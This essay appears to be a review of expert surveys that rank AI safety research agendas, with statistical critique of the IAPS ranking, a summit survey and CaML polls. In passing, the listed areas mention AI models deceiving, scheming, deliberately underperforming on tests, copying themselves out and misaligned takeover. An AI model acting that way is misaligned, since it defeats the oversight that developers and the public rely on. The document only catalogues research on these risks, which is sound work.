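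### Using predictions to find better answers

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, found two more ambitious uses for paired answers. His Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is a way of paying people for honest answers when nobody can check them. The "surprisingly popular" rule is a way of choosing the right answer when the majority may be wrong. It selects the answer that is more popular than people predict (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*).

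Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the rule with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people say east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California. The rule works like this:

1. Everyone answers the question. Suppose 30% say west and 70% say east.
2. Everyone predicts how others will answer. Those who say west know that their answer is unusual and predict, on average, that 15% will say west. Those who say east predict that only 10% will.
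3. The organiser averages the predictions. The average for west is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%, which leaves 88.5% for east.
4. The organiser compares the two sets of figures. West received 30% against a predicted 11.5%, and east received 70% against a predicted 88.5%. West is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it.

West is correct, since Reno is about 86 miles west of Los Angeles.

The truth serum uses the same comparison to score each answer. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. If everyone in the example makes their group's average prediction, the geometric means are about 11.3% for west and 88.5% for east. West then scores ln(0.30/0.113), or about 0.98, and east scores ln(0.70/0.885), or about −0.23.

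Honest answers earn higher scores because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, as Dawes described. Each person therefore expects their true answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. Weaver and Prelec tested the method with questionnaires that asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and people whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of these.

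Honest answers can still be wrong, so the surprisingly popular rule needs a further argument. Prelec and colleagues give one using the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if it were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People know these figures but aren't sure whether it is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes, with an average prediction of, say, 75%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% say yes. The other 40% say no, which is more than the predicted 25%, so the rule correctly selects no. More generally, an answer gets more votes if it is true than if it is false, so people who aren't sure whether the true answer is true will underestimate its votes.

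Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It has done less well at predicting future events, which is more like judging the prospects of a research agenda. When Rutchick and colleagues had students predict 216 American football games, the rule was right 51.4% of the time and the majority 53.9%. Among the students who had done best on a football quiz, the rule did slightly better than the majority, at 60.2% against 59.0%.

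### Could a survey of agendas use the rule?

An agenda survey would first need a question with a definite answer, unlike "How promising is interpretability?" A better question might be whether, given current evidence, interpretability tools are more likely than not to detect a specified kind of deception by 2030. Respondents would also have to predict the percentage of their colleagues who hold a view, as in the NLP survey, rather than rate how strongly they agree that the community holds it.

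Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) point out in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* that the simple rule is guaranteed to work only when there are two possible answers. Their method for more than two requires people to give a probability for every answer, and some of them must also forecast the group's average probabilities.

Rankings are harder still, because the full version of the rule treats every possible order as a separate answer and asks people to predict how common each one will be. People would have to make 24 predictions for AE Studio's four groups, and about 10¹⁶⁸ for the 105 areas in the IAPS survey. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues made the task manageable in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) by asking for simpler predictions and comparing the options two at a time. But they tuned their method on questions with known answers, such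 as which countries have the most people, and nobody has a correct ranking of past agendas by promise that could be used the same way.

The rule also depends on respondents having separate evidence. Chen and colleagues say that their weaker version of this assumption would fit poorly if everyone relied on the same few news sources. Alignment researchers may be in a similar position, since AE Studio's respondents complained that a few leading thinkers have too much influence.

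Recruitment could also distort the rule's result. Suppose 20% of the field favours theory and everyone knows it, but theorists are keener to fill in surveys and make up 35% of the respondents. Theory will then be surprisingly popular only because of who answered. Prelec and colleagues note that a respondent might also deliberately help a favourite option by predicting low support for it, and they suggest truth-serum payments as a deterrent. Small payments may not be enough if a survey might influence grants worth millions of dollars.

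Prelec and colleagues present the rule as suitable for claims that nobody can verify, and in theory it is, because the calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But if the available evidence is misleading, the rule will give the wrong answer even with ideal respondents. Real respondents may also violate its assumptions, and nobody can detect this without knowing the correct answer.

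The NLP survey's question about explainable models shows the difficulty. Half of respondents agreed that most recent research on such models was on the wrong track, while the average prediction was 36%. A vote would be a tie, but the surprisingly popular rule would favor the critics' answer. The critics may have known something that others didn't, or they may have kept quiet in public, so that their colleagues underestimated how many of them there were. An unfashionable opinion can be surprisingly popular for the second reason alone, whether or not it is true. Anyone can check the answer about Reno on a map, but there is no such check for explainable models. One respondent wasn't even sure whether "on the wrong track" meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solutions.

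## What did specialists say when they rated 105 areas one by one?

O'Brien and colleagues asked about 105 narrow areas, compared with AE Studio's four broad groups, and sent their questions mainly to people who had published on those areas. Respondents rated forecasting, testing and monitoring dangerous abilities highest. They thought protecting AI systems from theft and tampering was important but hard to advance, and they rated the mathematics of deep learning lowest. The broad pattern is fairly believable, but the exact ranking isn't, because many scores come from only three or four people.

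### How the survey worked

The researchers built their list from published overviews, mainly a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs). They revised it after talking to about 15 experts and running a pilot. The survey did not cover governance. Respondents suggested another 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105 areas.

The researchers invited 470 people on 21 December 2024 and another 45 in February, after noticing that some categories had few answers. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 (10.3%) had taken part. Other surveys of AI experts have had higher response rates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey that experts answer over several rounds), 163 of the 826 people whose invitations its researchers could track (20%) completed the survey.

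Respondents picked the headings that matched their expertise and rated the areas under each, skipping any they didn't know well. For importance, O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, to give experts from different backgrounds a concrete standard. They noted that nuclear regulators also set numerical safety goals.

For tractability, respondents judged whether about $10 million over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". The researchers multiplied the two mean ratings to get the promise score because they thought an area should do well on both to get priority.

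The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, which is about ten areas per person but only about five people per area. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, so the ranking covers 76 areas rather than 105. The excluded areas include all 24 under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and non-LLM systems. The researchers had spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories, but few specialists in these ones answered, so the areas were dropped for lack of ratings, not because of low marks. The ranking also leaves out tests of whether AI can do AI research, an awkward gap now that Anthropic has had AI agents doing alignment research.

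### The leading areas

O'Brien and colleagues published this list of the 15 most promising areas. The numbers of raters are in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and scaling on particular tasks | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
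| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting latent or unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Multi-agent evaluations and metrics | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Measuring cyber threats from advanced AI | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
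| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |
| 11 | Safety and emergent functions when agents interact | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
| 12 | Mechanisms and limits of LLM reasoning | 17.50 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) |
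| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 17.00 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

Researchers who study emergence try to forecast which new abilities will appear as developers train larger models. One respondent worried that this work would also advance capabilities with harmful uses, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Neither rating question covered such side effects. Latent capabilities are abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests, for example because it underperforms on purpose.

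Evaluations did very well here, as they did in AE Studio's survey. The results for interpretability were more mixed. Respondents liked work that checks whether interpretability methods are reliable and puts them to use, but they ranked the foundations of interpretability 55th and the analysis of features and circuits (attempts to identify the working parts inside a network) 60th. AE Studio's survey gave respondents no way to say they liked only the practical side.

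All six areas of research on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 18. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign of growing concern, but a single survey can't show growth. No more than seven people rated any of the six areas, and they were probably much the same people each time, because respondents chose a heading first and then rated the areas under it. If these people tended to give high ratings, every multi-agent area would have ranked higher as a result. Comparing each person's ratings with that person's average would partly correct for this, but the published tables contain only group results.

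The list of 15 also breaks the researchers' stated rule of keeping only areas with a mean of at least 4.0 on both questions. The areas in 11th and 12th place have tractability means of 3.86 and 3.50. Two areas outside the list do meet the rule: work on transparency and communication between agents, in 16th place (4.00 and 4.25), and pluralistic value alignment, in 19th (4.00 on both). Exactly 15 areas pass, so the researchers may have printed the top 15 by promise instead of the 15 that passed. Their discussion puts evaluation methodology 12th, which is where it ranks among the areas that pass. This looks like a mistake in the write-up, and it doesn't affect the scores.

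### Important but hard to advance

O'Brien and colleagues also listed the areas with high importance ratings and the largest gaps between importance and tractability.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank on promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Mechanisms and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
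| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Security of model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Six of the nine are about security. Confidential computing, for example, uses special hardware to keep a model's weights and data secret even while the model runs. Two others come from alignment research. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it knows, and iterated distillation and amplification means using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones.

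The areas listed as hard are hard relative to the others. Specialists rated only access control and self-copying on the pessimistic side of the scale's midpoint of 3. Research on the mechanisms of LLM reasoning is on both the list of most promising areas and the list of hard ones.

### The bottom of the table and the disagreements

The three lowest-rated areas are all in machine learning theory: how training searches for a good model (4.67), why training algorithms favour some solutions over others (6.22), and why very large networks can generalise better than smaller ones (6.67). O'Brien and colleagues concluded that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory. However, three people rated each of these areas, very likely the same three.

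The survey treats theoretical alignment research as a separate category, and 10 to 12 people rated each area in it. The highest-ranked area, designing formally verifiable AI systems, came 45th. Decision theory came 53rd, and applying control theory to AI safety came 72nd with a score of 8.04. These results are better evidence that specialists expect fairly little from theory, and they are consistent with the low rating AE Studio's respondents gave it.

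The researchers measured disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and averaged the variances for the two questions. The most divisive area was verifiable architectures, at 2.80, followed by feature and circuit analysis at 2.56 and datacentre security at 2.21. If people picked among the five possible ratings at random, the variance would be about 2, so opinions on verifiable architectures were more spread out than random ratings. This suggests that some respondents thought the area was vital and others thought it was nearly hopeless, although it ranks in the middle of the table. Four of the ten most divisive areas concern hardware or infrastructure.

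Respondents agreed most about detecting latent capabilities, where the combined variance was 0.29 across 16 raters, followed by multi-agent security, interpretability validation, evaluation methodology and agent oversight. Some of this agreement arises because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to differ. But 0.29 is low even for a mean of 4.38, where the largest possible variance is about 2.1, compared with 4 for a mean of 3.

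### How much one rating can move

All three people who rated the importance of the top area, emergence, gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its mean importance would have been 4.33, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 18.4, and it would have dropped from first place to sixth.

A fourth person rated the tractability of emergence but not its importance. If that person had also given it a 3 for importance, its mean importance rating would have been 4.5, and it would have tied with cyber evaluations for fourth place.

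The same change matters much less with 16 raters. If one rater of latent capabilities had rated its importance two points lower, the mean would have fallen from 4.38 to 4.25 and the promise score from 18.59 to 18.06. The area would still have dropped two places, because only 0.6 points separate sixth place from tenth.

The exact order means little, given the uncertainty in the scores. For latent capabilities, the area with the most raters, the published variances imply a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 20 on the promise score, a range that covers every area from fourth place to sixteenth. This assumes that the raters were a random sample and that their two marks varied independently. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for the importance of emergence because all three ratings were identical, but three people's agreement doesn't make the true value certain.

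The large differences are harder to explain by chance. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI system's judgements help train another, scored 8.68 with ten raters, ten points below latent capabilities. Luck alone is very unlikely to have produced that gap, though a difference in who rated each area might have contributed.

### Shrinking small samples towards the average

Areas with few raters tend to land at the top or bottom of a ranking because their averages vary more. Five of the six areas in the top and bottom three (emergence, CBRN evaluations and the three theory areas) had only three importance ratings each.

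Statisticians often deal with this by shrinking each average towards the overall one, and they shrink small samples the most. If an area has n ratings with mean m, and the mean of all ratings in the survey is M, the adjusted mean is

(n × m + k × M) / (n + k)

This is the same as giving every area k extra ratings at the survey average. Across the 76 ranked areas, the average rating was 3.86 for importance and 3.55 for tractability. With k = 4, emergence has an adjusted importance of (3 × 5.00 + 4 × 3.86) / 7, or 4.35, and an adjusted tractability of (4 × 4.25 + 4 × 3.55) / 8, or 3.90. The product is about 17.0, compared with 21.25 before the adjustment.

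| Area | Published score | Published rank | Adjusted score | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4 | 17.7 | 1 |
| Detecting latent capabilities | 18.59 | 6 | 17.6 | 2 |
| Emergence and scaling | 21.25 | 1 | 17.0 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception and scheming | 20.19 | 3 | 16.8 | 4 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 14 | 16.6 | joint 5 |
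| CBRN evaluations | 20.22 | 2 | 16.3 | 8 |

The choice of k = 4 is arbitrary. The right value is larger when raters of the same area disagree a lot, and smaller when the areas really differ a lot. Emergence stays first with k = 1, but either agent oversight or latent capabilities replaces it with any whole number from 2 to 8.

Shrinkage is generally sensible, but it can be wrong about a particular area. Emergence, for example, might deserve three 5s. Shrinkage also corrects only for chance. If all the raters of an area are biased in the same direction, adding ratings at the survey average will hide some of the bias without removing its cause.

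### Specialists rating their own areas

O'Brien and colleagues had chosen example papers for each area, and they started by inviting those papers' first authors because they wanted respondents who had researched the exact topics in the survey. They then added some co-authors and others they found through further reading and recommendations. As a result, many respondents probably rated the value of their own work, and the tractability question in particular was about whether $10 million for their area would be well spent.

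The researchers told people to stick to their own expertise partly to make the bias toward one's own area more uniform. If everyone overrates their own area by half a point, the scores are too high but the order hardly changes. This works only if the bias is similar across areas, and research on earlier technology forecasts suggests it may not be.

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied large surveys about future technology in Germany and Austria. The more experts said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were, partly because they underestimated the difficulty of putting inventions into practice. Experts in business had a stronger optimism bias than those in universities or government. If the same is true of AI, ratings would favor areas with many industry researchers over academic ones. Tichy recommended panels that mix top specialists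 with people who know the subject less well.

Studies of grant review give conflicting answers. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that evaluators at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have made funding decisions worse.

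However, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that specialists were harsher on work close to their own. They randomly assigned each of 142 medical researchers about 15 of 150 proposals and hid the applicants' names. Differences in how close proposals were to the evaluator's expertise accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues attributed this to specialists noticing more flaws. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found the same tendency in 1,450 ordinary reviews in which the names were visible. They suggest that Li's result differed partly because Li measured how often reviewers cited an applicant, which may reflect professional connections as well as shared expertise.

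The technology forecasts are probably the closest comparison to the IAPS survey. Grant review is less similar because a reviewer judges one proposal, often from a competitor, and loses nothing by finding a flaw. IAPS respondents judged whole areas and might benefit if funders believed their answers. They are therefore more likely to be optimistic, especially about tractability, though their extra knowledge as specialists is still valuable.

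The survey has a little evidence that specialists don't simply favor their own fields. The respondents who rated the three lowest-ranked areas had chosen deep learning theory as an area of expertise, and they still gave two of those areas a mean importance of 2. Perhaps they valued the work for reasons other than preventing disasters. On the other hand, 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. That isn't very surprising, since they each rated about ten areas from subjects they chose themselves, though O'Brien and colleagues called it a strong signal for funders.

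Nobody can settle the question with the existing data, because the survey was anonymous and didn't record whether people were rating their own area. The researchers suggest that a future survey should ask about this and use the answers in the analysis. Asking some people to rate neighbouring areas as well would show whether outsiders who understand the work rate it lower.

### Two years and $10 million

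O'Brien and colleagues chose a scale of $10 million over two years because it was practical for organisations that had to decide soon what to fund. They wanted to know the value of extra work in the near term, and accepted that this would disadvantage projects that needed more money or time. A funder with about $10 million to spend should find the question useful, but it would be a mistake to treat the resulting ranking as a list of the best research to support at any scale.

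Suppose $10 million spent on evaluations would remove one unit of risk. The first $40 million spent on secure hardware would achieve nothing measurable, but $50 million would remove ten units. At that level of spending, the hardware project would remove twice as much risk per dollar, yet an honest respondent would have to give it a low tractability mark. A similar effect may explain why access control tied for third place on importance but came 44th on promise.

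The word "measurable" may also have raised the ratings for evaluations. Evaluations are designed to measure things, so researchers can easily point to progress after two years, such as a new or more reliable test. Respondents who commented on evaluation methodology stressed its many opportunities for measurable progress. It is harder to say what two years of progress would look like in embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

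For work on security, O'Brien and colleagues recommended coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million and lasting two to five years. This is reasonable if respondents thought $10 million was too little. But they may have thought the obstacle was something money can't easily fix, such as companies that don't want to slow down their staff with stricter access rules. The survey has no question about larger sums, so we can't tell from its ratings which explanation is right.

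The later ranking in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens without the fixed budget. In a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities, and seven more experts judged how difficult each would be. The paper then ranked the priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. "Cost" meant the total effort, including coordination and organisational complexity, and the cost-effectiveness measure also accounted for how much people were already doing.

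Confidential computing came fourth on importance and a tamper-proof module for storing model weights came eighth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Only two priorities made both lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and managing the risks of AI agents. The security company Irregular, which co-wrote the agenda, writes in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

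The budget in the IAPS question is therefore probably not the only reason that security work got low tractability marks. The comparison is fairly weak, though, because there were few experts and a measure that counts effort still disadvantages large projects. There is also a conflict of interest, since Irregular sells security testing, and specifications for such testing came second on cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this and asked independent reviewers to check for its influence.

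A better test would be to ask the same specialists about $10 million over two years and then about $100 million over ten. If the rating for access control rose sharply with the larger, longer budget, money and time would be the likely obstacles. If it stayed near 2.75, funders would have a reason to look for other obstacles before paying for a large programme.

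## Which areas do researchers call neglected or underfunded?

Leaders at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wanted more resources for stopping people from seizing power with AI, and slightly fewer for stopping AI systems from seizing it themselves. When they voted on types of work, technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14. These answers don't identify an underfunded technical agenda, and no other survey does so convincingly. In 2024, AE Studio's respondents described neglected approaches in their own words, but Berg and colleagues reported no counts. CaML's polls cover a few technical areas, though voters disagreed about what the statements meant. An informal survey asked people with grantmaking experience for exchange rates between researchers, journalists, policy work and money.

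### More for human takeover, slightly less for misalignment

The summit's organisers scored the question about resources on the current margin by counting "much less" as −2, no change as 0 and "much more" as +2, then averaging the answers.

| Risk or field | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures (making the long-run future go well, beyond avoiding catastrophe) | +0.51 |
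| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The result for human takeover is clear within this group, since 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more. The result for misaligned AI is not clear, because the mean of −0.14 would have been zero if eight respondents had chosen an answer one step higher.

The organisers were still surprised that this audience didn't want more work on misalignment. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, so complacency about the future can't explain it. The organisers divided people by the year they thought AGI would become more likely than not. Those who named 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those who named a later year leaned substantially towards fewer.

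Respondents who expect AGI later may think AI companies will take on more of the work as models improve, which would leave other risks more neglected. They may also worry less about misalignment. Respondents who expected AGI sooner did tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). The organisers didn't ask for reasons. The pattern could also be chance, since there are many ways to split 59 people in two, so a later survey should check whether it holds.

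In the separate vote on sub-fields, respondents could each choose up to three. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. About nine of the 58 respondents (15%) chose technical AI safety research.

Technical research came tenth, but it did about as well as it would have if respondents had no particular view of it. If everyone had cast all three votes at random, about 21% of respondents would have chosen each of the 14 sub-fields. With two votes each, it would have been 14%. Respondents favored work with governments and companies, but that doesn't mean they thought technical research was a waste.

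### A fixed budget or a growing one?

The score for misaligned AI also depends on which kind of budget respondents had in mind, so two people with identical priorities could answer differently.

| Area | Fixed budget | Growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | +1 | +2 |
| Better futures | +1 | +2 |
| Misaligned AI | −1 | +1 |
| Bioterrorism | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | +6 |

If 57% of respondents answered like the first person and 43% like the second, misaligned AI would get a mean of −0.14, as in the real survey, even though everyone would rank the priorities in the same order. If the proportions were reversed, the mean would be +0.14, and a reader would conclude that the community wanted more work on misalignment.

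If every respondent imagined a fixed budget, each person's funding changes would sum to zero. If each point on the scale also represented the same amount of money, each person's scores would sum to zero, and so would the mean scores across all areas. The three means above sum to +1.15, so the means for the remaining areas would have to sum to about −1.15.

The scores would cancel only roughly, because people may think in percentages. Taking 10% from an area with $100 million might count as "less" (−1), and using that $10 million to double a small area might count as "much more" (+2). The scores would then sum to +1 even though total funding hasn't changed. But a person who marks every area "more" can't be imagining a fixed budget. The organisers could find these people by adding up each respondent's scores.

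A better approach would be to ask respondents to divide 100 points among the areas and show them the current division first. With invented figures, one person's answer might look like this:

| Area | Current share | Preferred share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Bioterrorism | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| Human takeover | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Better futures | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 |

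This respondent wants to cut misalignment work but still give it half of the total. On the summit's scale, they would answer "less", which a reader could easily mistake for a low opinion of the area. The 100-point question also shows how large a change people want.

If the budget is growing, the organisers could instead ask people to divide 100 points of new money. An area might then get no new money but keep its existing funding. The fixed-budget version requires a decent estimate of how money is currently divided. In both versions, people may give an area more points simply because the list splits it into several entries.

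Respondents' comments suggest that they were answering somewhat different questions. One thought all the areas deserved much more support, so rated them by how neglected they seemed. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. A third wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have marked it "much more" because the alternatives looked fragile.

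"Resources" is vague as well. In many of the memos written for the summit, attendees argued that AI safety is short of talent rather than funding. Someone who believes this might want many more good people in an area but see little use for extra money. Another respondent said the sub-field question depended heavily on who gave the money and how. They thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could lead organisations than to run more programmes for juniors, but the survey put both under field-building.

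### Who attended, and what they had read

The objection about circulated memos applies most strongly to the strongest result. The critic had in mind several widely read memos by prominent people that promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover.

The organisers' representative acknowledged that some talks on the agenda had also stressed this risk and that some people had answered after reading the material. But attendees had voted heavily for the memos on risks from aligned AI, while some other memos the organisers had highlighted got fewer votes. The representative added that disagreements about how the community spent its resources had partly prompted the survey, so many people would already have had opinions.

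This is a reasonable defence, but popularity among attendees doesn't show that the memos had no influence. The representative also admitted to lacking full data on how many people answered before reading them. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could compare early answers with late ones. A score already near +0.78 before people saw the memos would be much better evidence of prior agreement.

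A second commenter was more concerned about missing schools of thought, and listed five that care about existential risk but differ from the circle around the summit:

- people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- researchers who study safety among many agents or in society as a whole
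- people close to Anthropic, whom the commenter considered more favourable to racing ahead.

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter had expected this, and suggested asking instead whether the organisers had invited each school's sharpest critics of the prevailing view. They guessed that the summit would get a middling score on that question. They also thought that any gathering of this size includes a few real thought leaders and many other people, so its average shouldn't be labelled "AI safety leaders".

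Another reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come to such a summit. The first point matters for the misalignment score, which varied with when respondents expected AGI. If people outside the room followed the same pattern, a sample with more people who expect AGI late would lean further towards cutting misalignment work. They might not follow it, since someone who expects AGI in 2060 may differ in many other ways from a summit guest who expects it in 2036.

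### Where would the next dollar do more good?

CaML's footnote about the next dollar is attached to the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, CaML reported a mean of −1.2 for the public and +1.2 for its panel, the largest gap between the two groups on any statement.

The panel's mean of +1.2 is uncertain, even setting aside who was on the panel. Its answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, the highest in the set. With 14 people, that gives a standard error of about 0.86, so a random sample from a population that was neutral on average could fairly easily produce a mean that high.

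The panel was also far from random. The reader who counted about five specialists in animal welfare or digital sentience also counted one person who works on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) and at least one more with an unusual focus on suffering. Together they make up about half the panel. The reader objected that CaML mentioned this only in a mild caveat at the end, and said nobody would claim that nearly half of core alignment researchers work on such topics. CaML called the criticism fair but said it helped to have people who had thought deeply about the subject. CaML's EA Forum post describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks, while its LessWrong post lists the same names without that description.

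The panel's makeup alone could explain the whole gap. If its seven suffering-focused members averaged +3.6 and the other seven averaged −1.2, like the public, the panel's mean would be +1.2. The panelists have thought deeply about s-risks, so their arguments are worth reading, but their average is a poor estimate of what alignment researchers believe. The public voters weren't typical either, since they had to vote on the EA Forum.

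Even though "at the margin" had been defined, some voters did not address what more money could buy. In the comments collected by Brazilek and colleagues, one voter argued that humanity can still work on s-risks if it survives, which is about the order in which to solve problems. Another compared the median piece of work in each field, though the next dollar might pay for something much better or worse than the median. A third did consider what more money could buy, but doubted that there was much alignment work that specifically reduces s-risks, and would have given it priority if there were.

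The scale also doesn't measure how much better people thought one area was than another, because CaML told voters to use their credence in the statement as their percentage of agreement. If the ends of the scale represent certainty, the public on average gave about a 38% chance that s-risk work is the better use of the next dollar, and the panel gave 62%. Someone certain that one area is 1% more valuable should agree completely, while someone who sees a 30% chance that it is 100 times more valuable should disagree, even though the second person has the stronger reason to fund it.

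Voters agreed more widely that s-risk research is not going well. Only three of 73 agreed that it was on track and making good progress, and none agreed strongly. Panelists and voters complained that the field lacks clear feedback and has few workable research directions. These problems could justify more funding or less, depending on whether money would fix them.

The statement about AI suffering and AI consciousness had a similar fault. CaML asked whether research on suffering had higher marginal value than research on consciousness, and told voters to consider the next dollar even if they thought understanding consciousness had to come first. One voter still disagreed on the grounds that it had to come first. Miles Tidmarsh of CaML explained that the group had deliberately left "consciousness" vague, to mean roughly the research people usually fund under that name. That definition might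 be practical for a funder, but voters need to know which projects it covers.

### Underrated by whom, and neglected compared with what?

A few statements compared technical approaches directly. In June 2026, in the first round of polls for *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked whether researchers underrate alignment to specific values relative to control. "Specific values" meant any goal for an AI system other than deferring to people.

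One voter mildly disagreed because both approaches seemed valuable compared with more popular agendas. This voter may well have wanted more money for both, but could not express that by voting on the statement. Another called control a waste of time. A third saw it as a less reliable but safer stopgap that could gain a few years, and preferred it to an incomplete alignment solution that might backfire. Voters do disagree about control, but a mean near the middle could come from a mix of people who think both areas are neglected, people who think neither is, and people who are unsure.

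In the second round, CaML asked whether understanding how language models learn is underrated relative to work on instilling specific behaviours. Its example was singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. CaML shows the result only in a chart, without discussion. Supporters in the comments argued that knowing how models learn would lead to better ways of teaching them good values, and that instilling specific behaviours is brittle by comparison. Another voter wrote that they had little idea how the AI safety community rates these areas.

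The main problem with the word "underrated", as that voter noticed, is that using it requires judging both how valuable an area is and how valuable other people think it is. AE Studio found that alignment researchers predict their colleagues' broad ranking well but misjudge some of their colleagues' other opinions. So two people who agree about the value of learning theory could vote in opposite directions if one thinks it is fashionable and the other thinks it is obscure.

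Respondents to the public poll disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering (standard deviation 3.1). A panelist who agreed that it does said that non-human mammals alone greatly outnumber people, but only a tiny minority of AI safety researchers take the risks to them seriously. A panelist who disagreed thought the topic was overrepresented compared with what people in general care about.

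These two could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an area gets enough effort. Suppose 3% of the field's effort goes to non-human suffering. That is 27 percentage points too little if the area's moral importance would justify 30%, but two points too much if the right standard is what the public would choose and the public would choose 1%. One public voter seemed to use yet another standard and disagreed partly because developers had already done a lot of work to make Claude care about animals. The voter also doubted that more of this work would do good, which is a separate question from how much has been done.

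CaML instructed people to count themselves as agreeing if they thought the field neglected animal suffering, digital suffering, or both. This makes it easier to agree but leaves unclear what neglect is measured against. A clearer version would be "The field should move at least 5% of its present effort to reducing non-human suffering, and take it from other AI safety work." People would still disagree about the moral question, but they would all be judging the same reallocation.

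Voters also named other areas they considered neglected. One chose agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, because barely anyone seemed to be working on it and interpretability would probably not be enough. The voter acknowledged that it might be too hard to become useful. Another, much like the summit's respondents, thought the field invested too little in preventing extreme concentrations of power and too much in preventing AI systems from scheming. The poll had no question about either area, so these single comments are useful as suggestions but don't show how many people agree.

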